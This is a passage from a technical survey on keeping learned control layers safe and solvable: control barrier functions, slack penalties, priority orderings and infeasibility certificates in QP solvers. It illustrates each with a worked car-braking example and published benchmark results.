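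Tscholl and colleagues instead simulate the backup path with the quadrotor's full dynamics. Their guarantee requires a smooth backup controller that respects the actuator limits and reaches the terminal set. They also had to change the barrier, because the first version and its gradient were both zero at zero speed. On the stopped part of the path, the constraint would have become 0 ≥ 0, which rules nothing out. They tested the backup method on a real quadrotor, using a map of obstacles reconstructed from images. The proof covers only the obstacles in that map, so the aircraft could still hit one that the reconstruction missed.

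### A racing filter that always returns an answer

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, learn the vehicle's dynamics, its ordinary controller and the barrier from data. They label a training state as safe if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, such as braking while steering, avoids a collision in a 1.5-second simulation. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m from a wall it could not steer around, would count as unsafe even though it has not yet hit anything. This labelling reclassified as unsafe 0.34% of the apparently safe states below 1 m/s and 4.37% of those above 4 m/s.

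At runtime, the QP chooses how fast to change the controls. The limits on the controls and on their rate of change are hard constraints, but each learned barrier constraint has a penalised slack variable. The QP is therefore feasible whenever the controls are within their limits, because holding them constant satisfies the hard constraints and the slack variables can absorb any violation of the barrier constraints.

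The QP had a solution at all 74,590 control steps recorded in the racing test, as the proof requires. This confirms that the implementation behaves as designed, but it does not measure safety, because the QP would have a solution even if the learned barrier were completely wrong. The evidence for safety comes from 200 simulated track layouts that the researchers had not used for tuning. The table gives the number of runs at 4 m/s.

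| Controller | Finished | Collided or left the track | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| Filter with the planner | 169 | 0 | 31 |
| Filter with the learned controller | 155 | 1 | 44 |

The filter eliminated the planner's unsafe runs, but more runs stalled. It also helped when the track was more slippery than those in the training data. On 16 layouts with friction reduced by 30%, the planner alone was unsafe in seven runs and the filtered planner in one. The slack variables were active in about 1% of steps, compared with 0.16% at normal friction.

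Removing a constraint on tyre grip showed that feasibility does not guarantee safety. The QP still had a solution at every step, but the car left the learned safe set. At 6 m/s, beyond the speeds the method was designed for, the front tyres reached their grip limit and the filter steered the car into the wall, even though its feasibility proof still applied.

### Covering the safe states with training examples

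Differentiable predictive control uses gradients through simulated trajectories to train a network that outputs controls directly. No solver runs in operation, so no QP can become infeasible. "Feasible" here means that the network's controls and the resulting states satisfy the constraints.

Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, ask whether a finite number of training examples can ensure that a network satisfies a discrete-time control barrier function (CBF) condition at every reachable safe state. For each state on a training trajectory, let r be the margin by which the network's action satisfies the condition. If moving the state by one unit can change this margin by at most L, then the network's action also satisfies the condition at every state within a distance r/L. If the balls of radius r/L around the training states together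 cover all the reachable safe states, the network satisfies the condition at all of them.

Wu and Drgoňa prove that finitely many neighbourhoods are enough, using the theorem that every open cover of a closed and bounded set has a finite subcover. Their proof starts with a neighbourhood around every reachable safe trajectory, so it assumes that the network already meets the condition strictly on all of them. It also assumes that a suitable sequence of controls exists from every safe starting state. For the car, this second assumption fails if "safe" means d ≥ 0, and holds only for a set such as v² ≤ 16d. Even then, a car exactly on the boundary has no margin, so its neighbourhood has radius zero and the designer has to exclude a thin strip of states.

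Wu and Drgoňa call the theorem an existence result and leave a constructive version to future work. A designer could check a finished network by calculating r and L and testing whether the balls cover the safe set, but the number of balls can be very large. With a margin of 0.1 and L = 10, each ball has a radius of 0.01. Covering a unit square takes at least 3,184 such balls, and covering a six-dimensional unit cube takes about 190 billion.

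In the simulations, constraint violations fell to zero as the number of training examples increased. The theorem predicts the same trend, but its proof relies on keeping the old neighbourhoods while adding new ones. Retraining changes the network, and therefore the margins and L, so the designer would have to check the old neighbourhoods again.

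## Relaxing constraints so that the solver always returns an answer

A wrong distance estimate or a wet road can leave even a recursively feasible controller with constraints that contradict each other. Slack variables let the solver return an answer in that case too. A slack variable s is the amount by which the answer may exceed a constraint, and the designer adds a price on it to the objective. With slack on the stopping rule, the braking layer becomes

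minimise a² + price(s)  subject to  −8 ≤ a ≤ 3,  a ≤ −v²/(2d) + s,  s ≥ 0

This relaxed problem has a solution whenever v²/(2d) is finite, because s can be as large as necessary. The penalty on s determines which solution the layer returns.

### Linear and squared prices

The simplest penalty on the slack s is linear, p × s. At 20 m/s with 40 m left to stop, the stopping constraint is a ≤ −5. Braking slightly less than this lowers a² at a rate of 10 per unit of slack, while the penalty rises by p per unit. If p is at least 10, violating the constraint does not lower the total, so the layer returns −5, the same answer as the original problem. If p is 6, it returns −3.

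The threshold of 10 is the stopping rule's multiplier, and the same relationship holds in general. In the KKT conditions of the relaxed problem, the penalty weight equals the multiplier of the relaxed constraint plus the multiplier of s ≥ 0. Neither multiplier can be negative, so the constraint's multiplier cannot exceed the weight. If the original problem needs a multiplier larger than the weight, the relaxed solution violates the constraint. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* states that if the original problem is feasible and the weight is greater than the norm of its multiplier vector, both problems have the same solution. Such a penalty is called exact.

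A squared penalty, (p/2)s², behaves differently because its slope, p × s, is zero when s is zero. A very small violation therefore adds almost nothing to the objective, so the layer always violates the stopping rule slightly when the rule is active. At 40 m, the layer returns −5p/(p + 2), which is −4.17 for p = 10 and −4.99 for p = 1,000.

Braking steadily at 4.17 m/s² stops the car in 48 m instead of 40 m. If the layer keeps recomputing its answer, the car brakes harder as it nears the obstacle but still hits it at about 1.6 m/s. At p = 1,000, even steady braking overshoots by only 8 cm.

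The designer can cancel this error by tightening the rule. At p = 1,000, the rule a ≤ −5.01 gives exactly −5. Any such margin would leave the original layer with no solution at 25 m, but the relaxed layer still returns −8 there. In *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) likewise tighten the limits on the system's state slightly and then add slack, so that a small violation of the tightened limit does not break the real one.

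### When a price that works on ordinary inputs is too low

The table shows the relaxed layer's answers at 20 m/s, with the brake limit still hard.

| Price | 40 m (a ≤ −5) | 25 m (a ≤ −8) | 20 m (a ≤ −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, p = 10 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Linear, p = 12 | −5 | −6 | −6 |
| Linear, p = 16 | −5 | −8 | −8 |
| Squared, p = 10 | −4.17 | −6.67 | −8 |
| Squared, p = 1,000 | −4.99 | −7.98 | −8 |

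A linear penalty with a weight of 12 is exact only down to a distance of 33.3 m, where the multiplier reaches 12. A designer who tested only distances around 40 m would therefore see no error. At 25 m, the original problem has a solution that stops the car in time, but the relaxed layer does not return it, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. At 20 m, the relaxed layer produces braking of only 6 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s instead of the 8.9 m/s that full braking would give.

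The squared penalty of 10 is worse than the linear penalty of 12 at 40 m but better at 20 m, because the slope of the squared penalty grows with the violation. Neither result on ordinary inputs predicts the result on the unfamiliar input.

The exact penalty theorem does not apply at 20 m because it assumes a feasible problem. For infeasible problems, a second theorem in the same paper shows that a large enough linear penalty weight gives the smallest possible total violation and, among the points that achieve it, the one with the lowest original objective value. The proof shows that any weight above L/c is sufficient, where L is the steepest slope of the objective and c is the slowest rate at which the total violation grows as the point moves away from the points of least violation. Within the brake and engine limits, a² is steepest at −8, where its slope has magnitude 16. Each unit of lost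 braking adds one unit of violation, so c is 1. Any weight above 16 is therefore sufficient, which agrees with the table. Such a weight works at every speed and distance, so the designer can set it before the system runs.

Choosing a very large penalty weight instead of calculating a sufficient one can cause numerical trouble. A solver that adds a quadratic penalty with weight p to the objective replaces Q with Q + pGᵀG. If Q is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the only constraint involves x₁ alone, with coefficient 1, the result is diag(1 + p, 1), whose condition number is about a million at p = 10⁶.

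### Choosing which constraints to relax

The relaxed problem above keeps the brake limit hard because penalising violations cannot make the brakes stronger. If the designer instead relaxes every constraint and minimises the sum of squared violations, the answer at 20 m is −9, the compromise that HardNet++ also approaches. The brakes would deliver only −8. Any other part of the system that relied on the −9 would calculate a stopping distance of 22.2 m, when the car needs 25 m.

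Linear penalties with equal weights on both constraints give −8 if the weights are high enough. Every point from −10 to −8 has a total violation of 2, so the layer returns the one with the best objective value, which is the gentlest braking. This result depends on the weights being equal. If the weight on the stopping rule exceeds the weight on the brake limit by 20 or more, the layer returns −10.

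Linear and squared penalties spread violations differently. Suppose two constraints require x ≤ 0 and a third requires x ≥ 3. With equal weights, linear penalties give x = 0, which satisfies the first two constraints and violates the third by 3, while squared penalties give x = 1, which violates all three. *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* uses a linear penalty because it tends to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

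In control, the usual choice is to keep the physics and the actuator limits hard and relax limits on the resulting state. Milios and colleagues, for example, keep the equations of motion and the control limits hard and add slack to the limits on position, speed and other state variables.

The hard constraints must still be consistent with each other for every input. The braking layer meets this requirement because −8 ≤ a ≤ 3 never changes. But if a network learned a force limit F and the problem kept 0 ≤ f ≤ F as a hard constraint, a negative F would leave no solution, however much slack the other constraints had.

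### Putting the constraints in order of priority

A priority ordering replaces prices with a ranking. The solver first minimises the violation of the most important constraints, then minimises the violation of the next group without making the first any worse, and considers the original objective last. In the braking layer, the order could be:

1. Satisfy the brake and engine limits. This leaves every a from −8 to 3.
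2. Within that range, minimise the violation of the stopping rule. At 40 m this leaves −8 to −5, and at 20 m it leaves only −8.
3. Among the remaining values, choose the gentlest braking.

The result is −5 at 40 m and −8 at 20 m, with no penalty weight to tune. However, each level may need its own solver call, and a strict ranking allows no trade-offs between levels. If staying in the lane ranked above keeping clear of an obstacle, the layer would allow a collision to avoid crossing the line by a centimetre.

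Karakas, Sadeghi Tabas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-ResNets for Subspace Preconditioning in Constrained Optimization*, build a priority order of constraints into a neural network instead of a solver. One stage of their network, MResOpt, produces an answer and corrects the high-priority violations, and the next adjusts that answer to reduce the low-priority ones. They tested it on a simulated 30-node power grid, giving the physical laws of power flow the highest priority, followed by limits on generators and voltages, and then limits on the power lines.

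The hardest test halved the line limits so that none of the test cases had a solution. The table compares average violations in the scaled units that power engineers use. DC3 is an earlier method that corrects all the inequalities together.

| Method | Physical laws | Generator and voltage limits | Line limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | 0.152 | 0.022 | 1.417 |
| DC3, solving the physics again after each correction | 0.0000001 | 0.0132 | 1.475 |
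| MResOpt | 0.0000003 | 0.0054 | 1.493 |

MResOpt produced slightly larger violations of the line limits in return for smaller violations of the generator and voltage limits, as its priority order was designed to do. The remaining violations show that training only encourages this order, whereas a solver that handled one priority level at a time would enforce it.

A stricter version of the network blocks training signals from the later stage to the earlier one. On random convex QPs, this version cut the high-priority violation from DC3's 0.053 to 0.0005, but the objective value rose from 0.9% to 7.2% above the optimum. On one class of non-convex problems, even its high-priority violation was worse than DC3's, at 0.177 against 0.090. People also have to supply the ranking because the method does not learn it. In a three-node test, reversing the ranking removed the advantage.

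### QPLayer: the solution of the closest feasible problem

During training, a layer needs gradients as well as answers. QPLayer, which Bambade and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, provides both for infeasible QPs without a price to tune. With all the constraints written as Gx ≤ h, it defines the output in two steps:

1. Find the shift s with the smallest ‖s‖² for which Gx ≤ h + s has a solution.
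2. Minimise the original objective subject to Gx ≤ h + s.

If the original problem is feasible, the shift is zero and the output is the ordinary solution. At 40 m, QPLayer therefore returns exactly −5, without the small error that a squared penalty introduces. At 20 m, the smallest shift loosens both the brake limit and the stopping rule by 1 m/s², and the output is −9. ProxQP, the underlying solver, finds the shift and the solution in a single run. The objective must still have a minimum, because shifting the constraints does not fix an unbounded problem.

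To differentiate the output, Bambade and colleagues replace the usual KKT conditions with four equations that hold in both cases:

- Qx + q + Gᵀλ = 0
- t = Gx − h
- max(0, min(0, t) + λ) = λ
- Gᵀmax(0, t) = 0

Each entry of the vector t is the amount by which x violates a constraint, or the remaining margin if the entry is negative. The third equation is complementary slackness for the shifted problem. The last equation means that no small change in x reduces the sum of squared violations. It holds at a = −9 because the brake limit and the stopping rule are both violated by 1, and changing a to reduce one violation increases the other by the same amount.

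The multipliers at this point are not unique. Stationarity requires only that the stopping rule's multiplier exceed the brake limit's by 18, so 18 and 0 work, as do 23 and 5. The linear system for the derivatives is therefore singular, and QPLayer takes a least-squares solution. The derivative of a is still well defined. At 20 m, increasing the estimate by one metre makes the braking gentler by 0.25 m/s². Clamping the stopping rule at the brake limit, by contrast, gives a gradient of zero there.

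Bambade and colleagues list gaps in the theory. They have not proved that these generalised derivatives always obey the chain rule, which backpropagation relies on, and the standard theorem for differentiating a solution requires a nonsingular matrix. Their proof that the backward pass has a solution also assumes that every constraint is violated. The braking layer at 20 m does not meet this assumption because the engine limit is not reached, yet the derivative still exists.

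The main experiment with QPLayer uses Sudoku, with 9,000 training puzzles and 1,000 test puzzles. The rules of Sudoku suggest constraints of the form Ax = 1, with a fixed right-hand side and a learned A. The known-point construction cannot represent this, because it computes the right-hand side from A. With QPLayer, training could begin with an A that made the equations inconsistent, and the loss included a penalty on the shift to push A towards values that made them consistent. The learned constraints were consistent with the rules by the end of the first pass through the data.

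Bambade and colleagues also rewrote the relaxed problem as a larger ordinary QP and gave it to OptNet. The violation stalled at around 0.001, and a batch took 8.99 seconds, compared with 0.45 for QPLayer. In a separate test that kept the problem feasible by construction, QPLayer made 33 prediction errors over the last five passes, compared with 162 for OptNet. That difference came from learning a linear objective instead of a quadratic one, so it doesn't show how well either layer handles infeasible problems.

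Penalising the shift makes sense for Sudoku, where consistent rules are the goal, but it can do harm when the network is estimating a fact about the world. In the braking layer at 20 m/s, the shift shrinks as the estimated distance rises and disappears at 25 m. A loss that penalised only the shift would train the network to output 25 m for an obstacle 20 m away, so the loss also needs a term for the error in the distance.

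### Elastic ODYN: squared slack on selected constraints

QPLayer treats every constraint as shiftable. To keep some of them hard, the designer has to add slack variables by hand, which makes the problem larger. Elastic ODYN, which Papatheodorou and colleagues published in June 2026, lets the designer mark each group of constraints as hard or elastic. It penalises violations s of the elastic constraints by ‖s‖²/(2γ), where γ is a small positive number. A smaller γ means a larger penalty, and the solver lowers γ as the violations shrink.

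The optimality conditions make each violation equal to γ times its multiplier, so the solver can eliminate the slack variables and add γ to the diagonal of its linear system. The system stays the same size as for the original problem, and a large penalty on violations does not make the entries of Q larger.

If both limits in the braking layer are elastic with penalty weight p = 1,000, their multipliers at 20 m are about 1,009 and 991. At p = 10,000 they are about ten times as large, so they mostly reflect the penalty weight. In robotics, a multiplier often represents a physical force, so Elastic ODYN takes a further step to correct the multipliers. It shifts the constraints by the violations it found and solves the resulting problem with hard constraints, starting from the answer it already has.

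Papatheodorou and colleagues compared the solver with ProxQP and Gurobi on the Maros–Mészáros set, a standard collection of difficult QPs. The table shows the percentage of problems each solver failed to solve, with and without relaxation.

| Accuracy | ODYN, hard | ODYN, elastic | ProxQP, hard | ProxQP, elastic | Gurobi, hard | Gurobi, elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (10⁻⁶) | 15.5% | 3.9% | 40.8% | 9.7% | 15.5% | 10.7% |
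| High (10⁻⁹) | 16.5% | 15.5% | 44.7% | 10.7% | 16.5% | 7.8% |

Elastic ODYN had the lowest failure rate at medium accuracy but the highest of the three elastic solvers at high accuracy, where relaxation barely helped it. Papatheodorou and colleagues attribute most of this weakness to the fact that the other solvers rescale the problem beforehand and repeatedly correct the solution of the linear equations, while theirs does neither. Even the lowest failure rate was 3.9%, so a solver can still fail on a relaxed problem that is guaranteed to have a solution.

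ODYN's developers also built five small infeasible problems with two variables each, such as one requiring both x₁ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≥ 1,200,000. Elastic ODYN solved all five at high accuracy, while ProxQP reached its iteration limit on all five and Gurobi on three. These results are weaker evidence than those from the standard collection because the problems are so small and the developers chose them to be awkward.

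The training test used the four-legged robot problem, in which the initial parameter estimates left no feasible contact forces. The six balance equations were elastic, and the 24 limits on the contact forces stayed hard. The loss penalised errors in the forces and the remaining imbalance. QPLayer with added slack variables converged about as well as Elastic ODYN, but Elastic ODYN's final estimates were slightly better, and its gradients were closer to those measured by changing the parameters slightly and solving again.

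In another set of about 800 such comparisons, the mean relative error stayed below 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. The comparisons left out cases where the small change switched a constraint on or off, which is where gradients are least reliable.

Selective relaxation changed where a humanoid robot's planned motion ended when the robot had two contradictory targets. The motion ended midway between them when both were elastic, but at the hard target when only one was elastic. In a walking task for a four-legged robot, relaxation produced a usable plan where the solver with hard constraints stalled, but the robot's feet sank slightly into the ground. All the experiments were simulations, and Papatheodorou and colleagues leave tests of the elastic version on real robots to future work.

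### An interior-point layer with a linear price

The 2024 layer in *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* relaxes every inequality with an extra slack variable that has its own linear penalty. An interior-point solver keeps its slack variables and multipliers positive as it approaches the solution. The extra variables would normally make each step much slower, but the layer eliminates them before factorising the matrix, which limits the increase in solving time to 5–20%.

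A linear penalty on constraint violations can leave the layer without a useful gradient. With a penalty weight of 12, the layer returns −6 for every distance estimate below 33.3 m, so small changes in the estimate have no effect. When computing gradients only, the paper replaces complementary slackness with the condition that each slack times its multiplier equals a small positive number κ. In one experiment, an optimiser had to find the upward force that would accelerate a resting block. When the search started from a force too weak to lift the block, the exact gradient was zero and the search stalled. With κ = 0.01, it succeeded from every starting force.

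This smoothing may not be enough for the braking layer. At 20 m, with the same κ and a penalty of 12, raising the required braking by 1 m/s² changes the answer by only about 0.0003 m/s². The more important fix is to raise the penalty to 16, which would correct the forward answer. The paper's experiments test the smoothing on feasible problems and do not measure how the elastic layer behaves on infeasible ones.

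### Slack in a driving policy

A network that computes the objective can also change the slack penalty needed for exactness. If the network learned to minimise 3a² instead of a², every multiplier in the braking layer would triple. A slack penalty of 16 would then give a = −2.67 at both 40 m and 20 m.

*From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses a differentiable MPC layer in which the equations of motion and the control limits are hard constraints, while the constraints that keep the car on the road and away from other vehicles have slack. The network chooses how heavily to weight steering, speed and other terms, but the weights at each step of the plan must add up to one. This keeps the multipliers bounded in practice, so a fixed coefficient on the linear slack penalty stays above them. The network can still give some steps more importance than others through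 a factor for each step, which also multiplies the slack penalty.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh took two driving networks that had learned by trial and error in simulation, replaced the final part of each with the MPC layer, and trained each modified network to imitate the original. The table shows the combined rate of collisions and leaving the road. Only the constrained versions include the road and vehicle constraints. None of the networks was trained on the Waymo scenes.

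| Network | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original | 24.5% | 18.1% | 29.8% |
| Small, unconstrained MPC | 22.4% | 22.0% | 28.0% |
| Small, constrained MPC | 18.0% | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Large, original | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Large, unconstrained MPC | 5.2% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Large, constrained MPC | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.6% |

The constraints helped both networks on the unfamiliar scenes, mostly by keeping the car on the road. But the layer received the true road map from the simulator, so the test covers unfamiliar traffic and roads but not perception errors. The plan also covers only one second, while stopping from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds. If the road appears narrower than the car, the program removes the road constraint, so no slack variable measures the violation.

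### Repairing a problem only when it fails

A program can also solve the original problem first and relax it only if the solver finds it infeasible. The program then finds the smallest relaxation that makes the constraints consistent, applies it and solves again. If the brake limit must hold, the stopping rule at 20 m has to be loosened by at least 2 m/s², so the rule becomes a ≤ −8 and the solver returns −8. This method keeps the exact solution whenever the original problem is feasible, and it doesn't require choosing a penalty weight.

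Infeasible problems take extra time because the solver must fail first, then find the smallest violation and then compute the final solution. A controller with a deadline has to reserve time for all three steps. In tests by Papatheodorou and colleagues, Gurobi's elastic mode, which restores feasibility and then solves the restored problem, had a median time per iteration of 1.88 milliseconds, compared with 0.48 for ODYN. The means were much higher, at 41.9 and 4.5 milliseconds, because a few large problems were far slower. Repair also depends on the solver detecting infeasibility, which qpth can fail to do.

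### Reading the slack

As with the clamped rule, the solver reports success even at 20 m, so the program has to return the slack along with the action. In the braking layer, if the linear penalty weight is at least 16, any slack beyond the solver's tolerance means that the original problem had no solution. With a weight of 12, the slack is 2 m/s² at 25 m even though a solution exists there, so slack may only mean that the weight is too low.

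With a squared penalty, detecting infeasibility requires a threshold on the slack, because the slack is positive whenever the stopping rule is active, even in a feasible problem. At p = 1,000, the slack is 0.010 m/s² at 40 m and 0.016 m/s² at 25 m, the largest value that any feasible problem can produce. An alarm set at 0.02 m/s² would therefore not go off during ordinary braking but would still detect almost every infeasible problem.

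Recorded slack can also show how often the original problem was infeasible, which most studies leave out. The hybrid framework for mixed-integer problems was tested on a robot planning a path around three obstacles. A network made 240 yes-or-no choices about which side of each obstacle to pass, and a relaxed QP with a linear slack penalty of 10,000 then computed the path. The solver returned a path every time, but if the penalty was high enough, every violation means that the network's choices had made the unrelaxed QP infeasible. This happened in 71.7% of the test cases when the network had learned only to imitate the best choices, in 8% when its training also penalised violations, and in 0.6% when it was trained without imitation.

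Even the best relaxed answer can be unsafe. At 20 m, the car still hits the obstacle under full braking, so the system has to pass the slack to whichever component decides whether to use that action or switch to another controller. Like the shortfall from the clamped rule, the slack can't be used to detect an error in the distance estimate.

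## Detecting infeasibility and wrong answers before the deadline

If a layer keeps all its constraints hard, there are no slack values to check, so the program depends on the solver to recognise an infeasible problem. The solver must also do this before the deadline. If a controller updates every 50 milliseconds, a proof of infeasibility that takes 80 milliseconds comes too late to use.

The three main families of QP solver are splitting methods, active-set methods and interior-point methods. All three can produce an infeasibility certificate, which is the set of weights in Farkas' lemma. They differ in how they find it and in whether the designer can know beforehand how long this will take.

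### Splitting methods: multipliers that never settle

OSQP is a splitting method that writes all the constraints as l ≤ Ax ≤ u and repeats three steps. It computes x from a linear system that ignores the limits, clips Ax to the limits to get a vector z, and then changes the multipliers y in proportion to the mismatch Ax − z. If the problem has a solution, the mismatch shrinks to zero and the multipliers converge.

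If there is no solution, the mismatch cannot vanish and the multipliers keep growing. *OSQP* (Stellato, Banjac and colleagues, 2019) explains that the change in y from one iteration to the next, δy, still converges to a certificate of infeasibility. In the braking layer at 20 m/s and 20 m, the first row is −8 ≤ a ≤ 3 and the second is a ≤ −10. a settles at −9, which misses each limit by 1. Every iteration then changes the two multipliers by equal amounts in opposite directions. Scaled so that its largest entry is 1, δy is (−1, 1), because OSQP gives the multiplier of a lower limit a negative sign.

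OSQP reports that the problem is infeasible when δy passes two tests:

‖Aᵀδy‖ ≤ ε‖δy‖  and  uᵀδy₊ + lᵀδy₋ ≤ −ε‖δy‖

Here ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, δy₊ keeps only the positive entries of δy, and δy₋ keeps only the negative ones. The default ε is 10⁻⁴. In the example, Aᵀδy is −1 + 1 = 0 and the second sum is −10 + 8 = −2, so δy passes both tests. OSQP rescales the problem internally but applies the tests in the original units.

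The multipliers drift in proportion to the size of the contradiction, so a small contradiction takes longer to distinguish from their ordinary movement. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025) point out in *EIQP* that this way of detecting infeasibility lacks an analysis of how many iterations it needs.

*GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (Baicev, Park and colleagues, December 2026) introduced OSQP-LF, a version of OSQP for graphics processors. OSQP-LF replaces the linear system with a single gradient step and can run up to 16 variants of the algorithm on the same problem in parallel, stopping as soon as one finds a solution or a certificate.

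OSQP-LF treats bounds on the variables separately from the other constraints, and its certificate also measures how much the constraints conflict. The vector δy tends to the solver's step size times the smallest possible mismatch. With −8 ≤ a ≤ 3 as the variable bounds, that mismatch is 2 m/s² at 20 m, the same shortfall that the clamped stopping rule hides.

The convergence proof for δy assumes a fixed step size and no restarts, but the actual solver changes its step size and restarts. This affects how soon the solver finds a certificate, but not whether the certificate is valid.

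OSQP-LF tests for a solution or a certificate only every 100 iterations, which can delay its answer. When it solves several different problems as one batch, it runs until all of them have finished, so one slow problem can delay the rest. A time-critical control problem should therefore have its own call.

### Active-set methods: a direction with no end

An active-set method guesses which constraints hold with equality at the solution, solves the problem for that guess, and then corrects it. Arnström, Bemporad and Axehill (2021), in *A Dual Active-Set Solver for Embedded Quadratic Programming Using Recursive LDLᵀ Updates*, present DAQP, which searches over the multipliers instead of over x. If it starts with an empty guess, it needs three steps for the braking problem at 20 m:

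1. With no constraints in the guess, a = 0. This violates the stopping rule, so the solver adds the rule.
2. Now a = −10, and the rule's multiplier is 20. This violates the brake limit by 2, so the solver adds the brake limit.
3. The two constraints cannot both hold with equality. Raising both multipliers by the same amount leaves a unchanged but improves the objective of the multiplier problem by 2 per unit. Neither multiplier falls to zero along the way, so the improvement never ends.

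In general, the solver looks for a direction p with Aᵀp = 0 and bᵀp < 0, where Ax ≤ b is the full list of constraints. If p has a negative entry, the solver moves the multipliers along p until one reaches zero, then drops that constraint and continues. If p has no negative entries, it is an infeasibility certificate. In the example, p has an entry of 1 for both the brake limit and the stopping rule.

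The search can sometimes stop even earlier. Any non-negative multipliers give a lower bound on the optimal objective value, and after step 2 that bound is 100. No acceleration between −8 and 3 has an objective value above 64, so the problem must be infeasible. Arnström and colleagues propose using these bounds to shorten searches over integer choices, but they also work here. If the bound stops rising during the search, that is also a sign that rounding errors are making the solver cycle.

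The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of constraints in the worst case. The designer can calculate the exact worst case before deployment when Q and the constraint matrix are fixed and only the vectors change over a known range, as in the braking layer. Wu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and does not cover problems whose matrices change, which rules out layers whose network computes G.

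The control test of DAQP used a simulated aircraft, with slack in the limits on its outputs so that a solution always existed. The reported times therefore don't show how long DAQP takes to detect infeasibility.

### Interior-point methods: two scalars, τ and κ

Interior-point methods approach the solution from inside the inequality constraints, but an ordinary one has no solution to converge to if the problem is infeasible. The homogeneous form fixes this by adding two non-negative scalars, τ and κ.

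Let w contain the problem's variables and multipliers, and let s contain the matching slacks. With all variables non-negative, the KKT conditions become s = Mw + c, with w ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and wᵢsᵢ = 0 for every i, where M and c hold the problem data. The homogeneous form is

s = Mw + τc,  κ = −wᵀMw/τ − cᵀw,  wᵢsᵢ = 0,  τκ = 0

The solver can always approach a point that satisfies these conditions, even if the original problem has no solution. Since τκ = 0, at most one of the two scalars can stay positive. If τ stays positive, w/τ contains the solution and its multipliers. If κ stays positive, τ tends to zero and w/κ is a certificate of infeasibility.

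The certificate shows that the KKT conditions have no solution, which happens when the constraints are infeasible or the cost is unbounded. To tell these cases apart, a program must check whether the certificate's multipliers alone combine the constraints into a contradiction. The braking layer doesn't need this check because its cost is never negative.

### EIQP: an iteration count known in advance

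An iteration limit guarantees that a solver stops, but not that its answer is usable. Wu and colleagues designed EIQP to reach a chosen tolerance ε, or detect infeasibility, in a number of iterations that does not depend on the problem data:

N = ⌈ log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1)) ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Here n is the number of variables plus the number of constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. A variable with a lower limit can be shifted so that its limit is zero, but one without a lower limit has to be split into a positive and a negative part, so it counts twice.

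EIQP first rescales the data and starts every variable at one, so that the sum of the products wᵢsᵢ and τκ is n + 1 and the error in the equations is at most n + 1. Each iteration then multiplies both the sum and the error by exactly 1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1). The formula gives the number of iterations needed to bring both down to ε.

For n = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the factor is about 0.959 and the starting total is 101, which gives 438 iterations. Tightening ε to 10⁻⁸ raises the count to 548. In the braking layer, measuring *a* from the brake limit leaves one variable and two constraints, so n = 3 and the solver takes 66 iterations at ε = 10⁻⁶.

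These iteration counts are high. According to Wu and colleagues, common interior-point methods usually take fewer than 50 iterations but have no proof of convergence and fail on some problems. EIQP also takes as long on an easy problem as on a hard one. This is only a small disadvantage for a controller with a fixed deadline, since the designer has to reserve time for the worst case anyway.

The detection test used 100 random infeasible problems at each of several condition numbers of Q, from 10 to a million. To make each problem infeasible, the researchers copied its first two constraints, reversed them and shifted them by one unit, so that the problem required both aᵀx ≤ b and aᵀx ≥ b + 1. EIQP detected every case. MATLAB's quadprog missed many, and missed more as the condition number rose. OSQP missed some both with its default settings and with tighter tolerances and a limit of 500,000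 iterations.

These contradictions were easy in one respect, because each involved two exactly opposite constraints with a clear gap between them. A network's errors are more likely to produce contradictions that involve many constraints or that make a problem only slightly infeasible. The test also contained no feasible problems, so a solver that reported every problem as infeasible would have scored 100% too.

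In a second experiment, MPC controlled the pitch of a simulated AFTI-16 aircraft, updating every 50 milliseconds. EIQP ran at ε = 10⁻⁸ on a desktop with an Apple M4 chip.

| Horizon (steps) | Time per solve | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

With a horizon of 20 steps, the solver meets the deadline with 2.4 ms to spare, but its answers already violate the constraints slightly. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the worse conditioning of longer problems, which need a smaller ε and therefore more time. They chose a horizon of 10 steps.

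The proof covers only the number of iterations, so the time per iteration has to be measured. In a cruise-control example, EIQP took 0.065 ms on average, about a fifth of the average time of quadprog's two algorithms, and detected the infeasibility that arose when the braking limit was lowered from 0.4 to 0.375 times gravity. The standard deviation was 0.008 ms, so the paper's certified maximum of 0.075 ms is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average. An interrupted solve could take longer on a computer that also runs other programs, so a designer should measure the slowest solve on the actual hardware under full load.

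### Libraries that return a number anyway

Many layers use solvers without any of these tests. Wong and colleagues reproduced qpth's silent failure on contradictory inequalities in a minimal example, using the neural network verifier Marabou to find an input that caused it. Their tests used PyTorch 1.8.1. They suggest that layers have an evaluation mode that checks feasibility and raises an error if the problem is infeasible.

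Other layer libraries handle infeasibility differently. *SCQPTH* (Butler, 2023) describes a differentiable layer modelled on OSQP that applies the same kind of test to δy. In Butler's comparison, Cvxpylayers, which turns CVXPY problems into layers, used a solver based on a homogeneous form, so that solver can produce certificates. For an infeasible problem, QPLayer returns the solution of the closest feasible problem, so its output looks normal unless the program also reads the shift.

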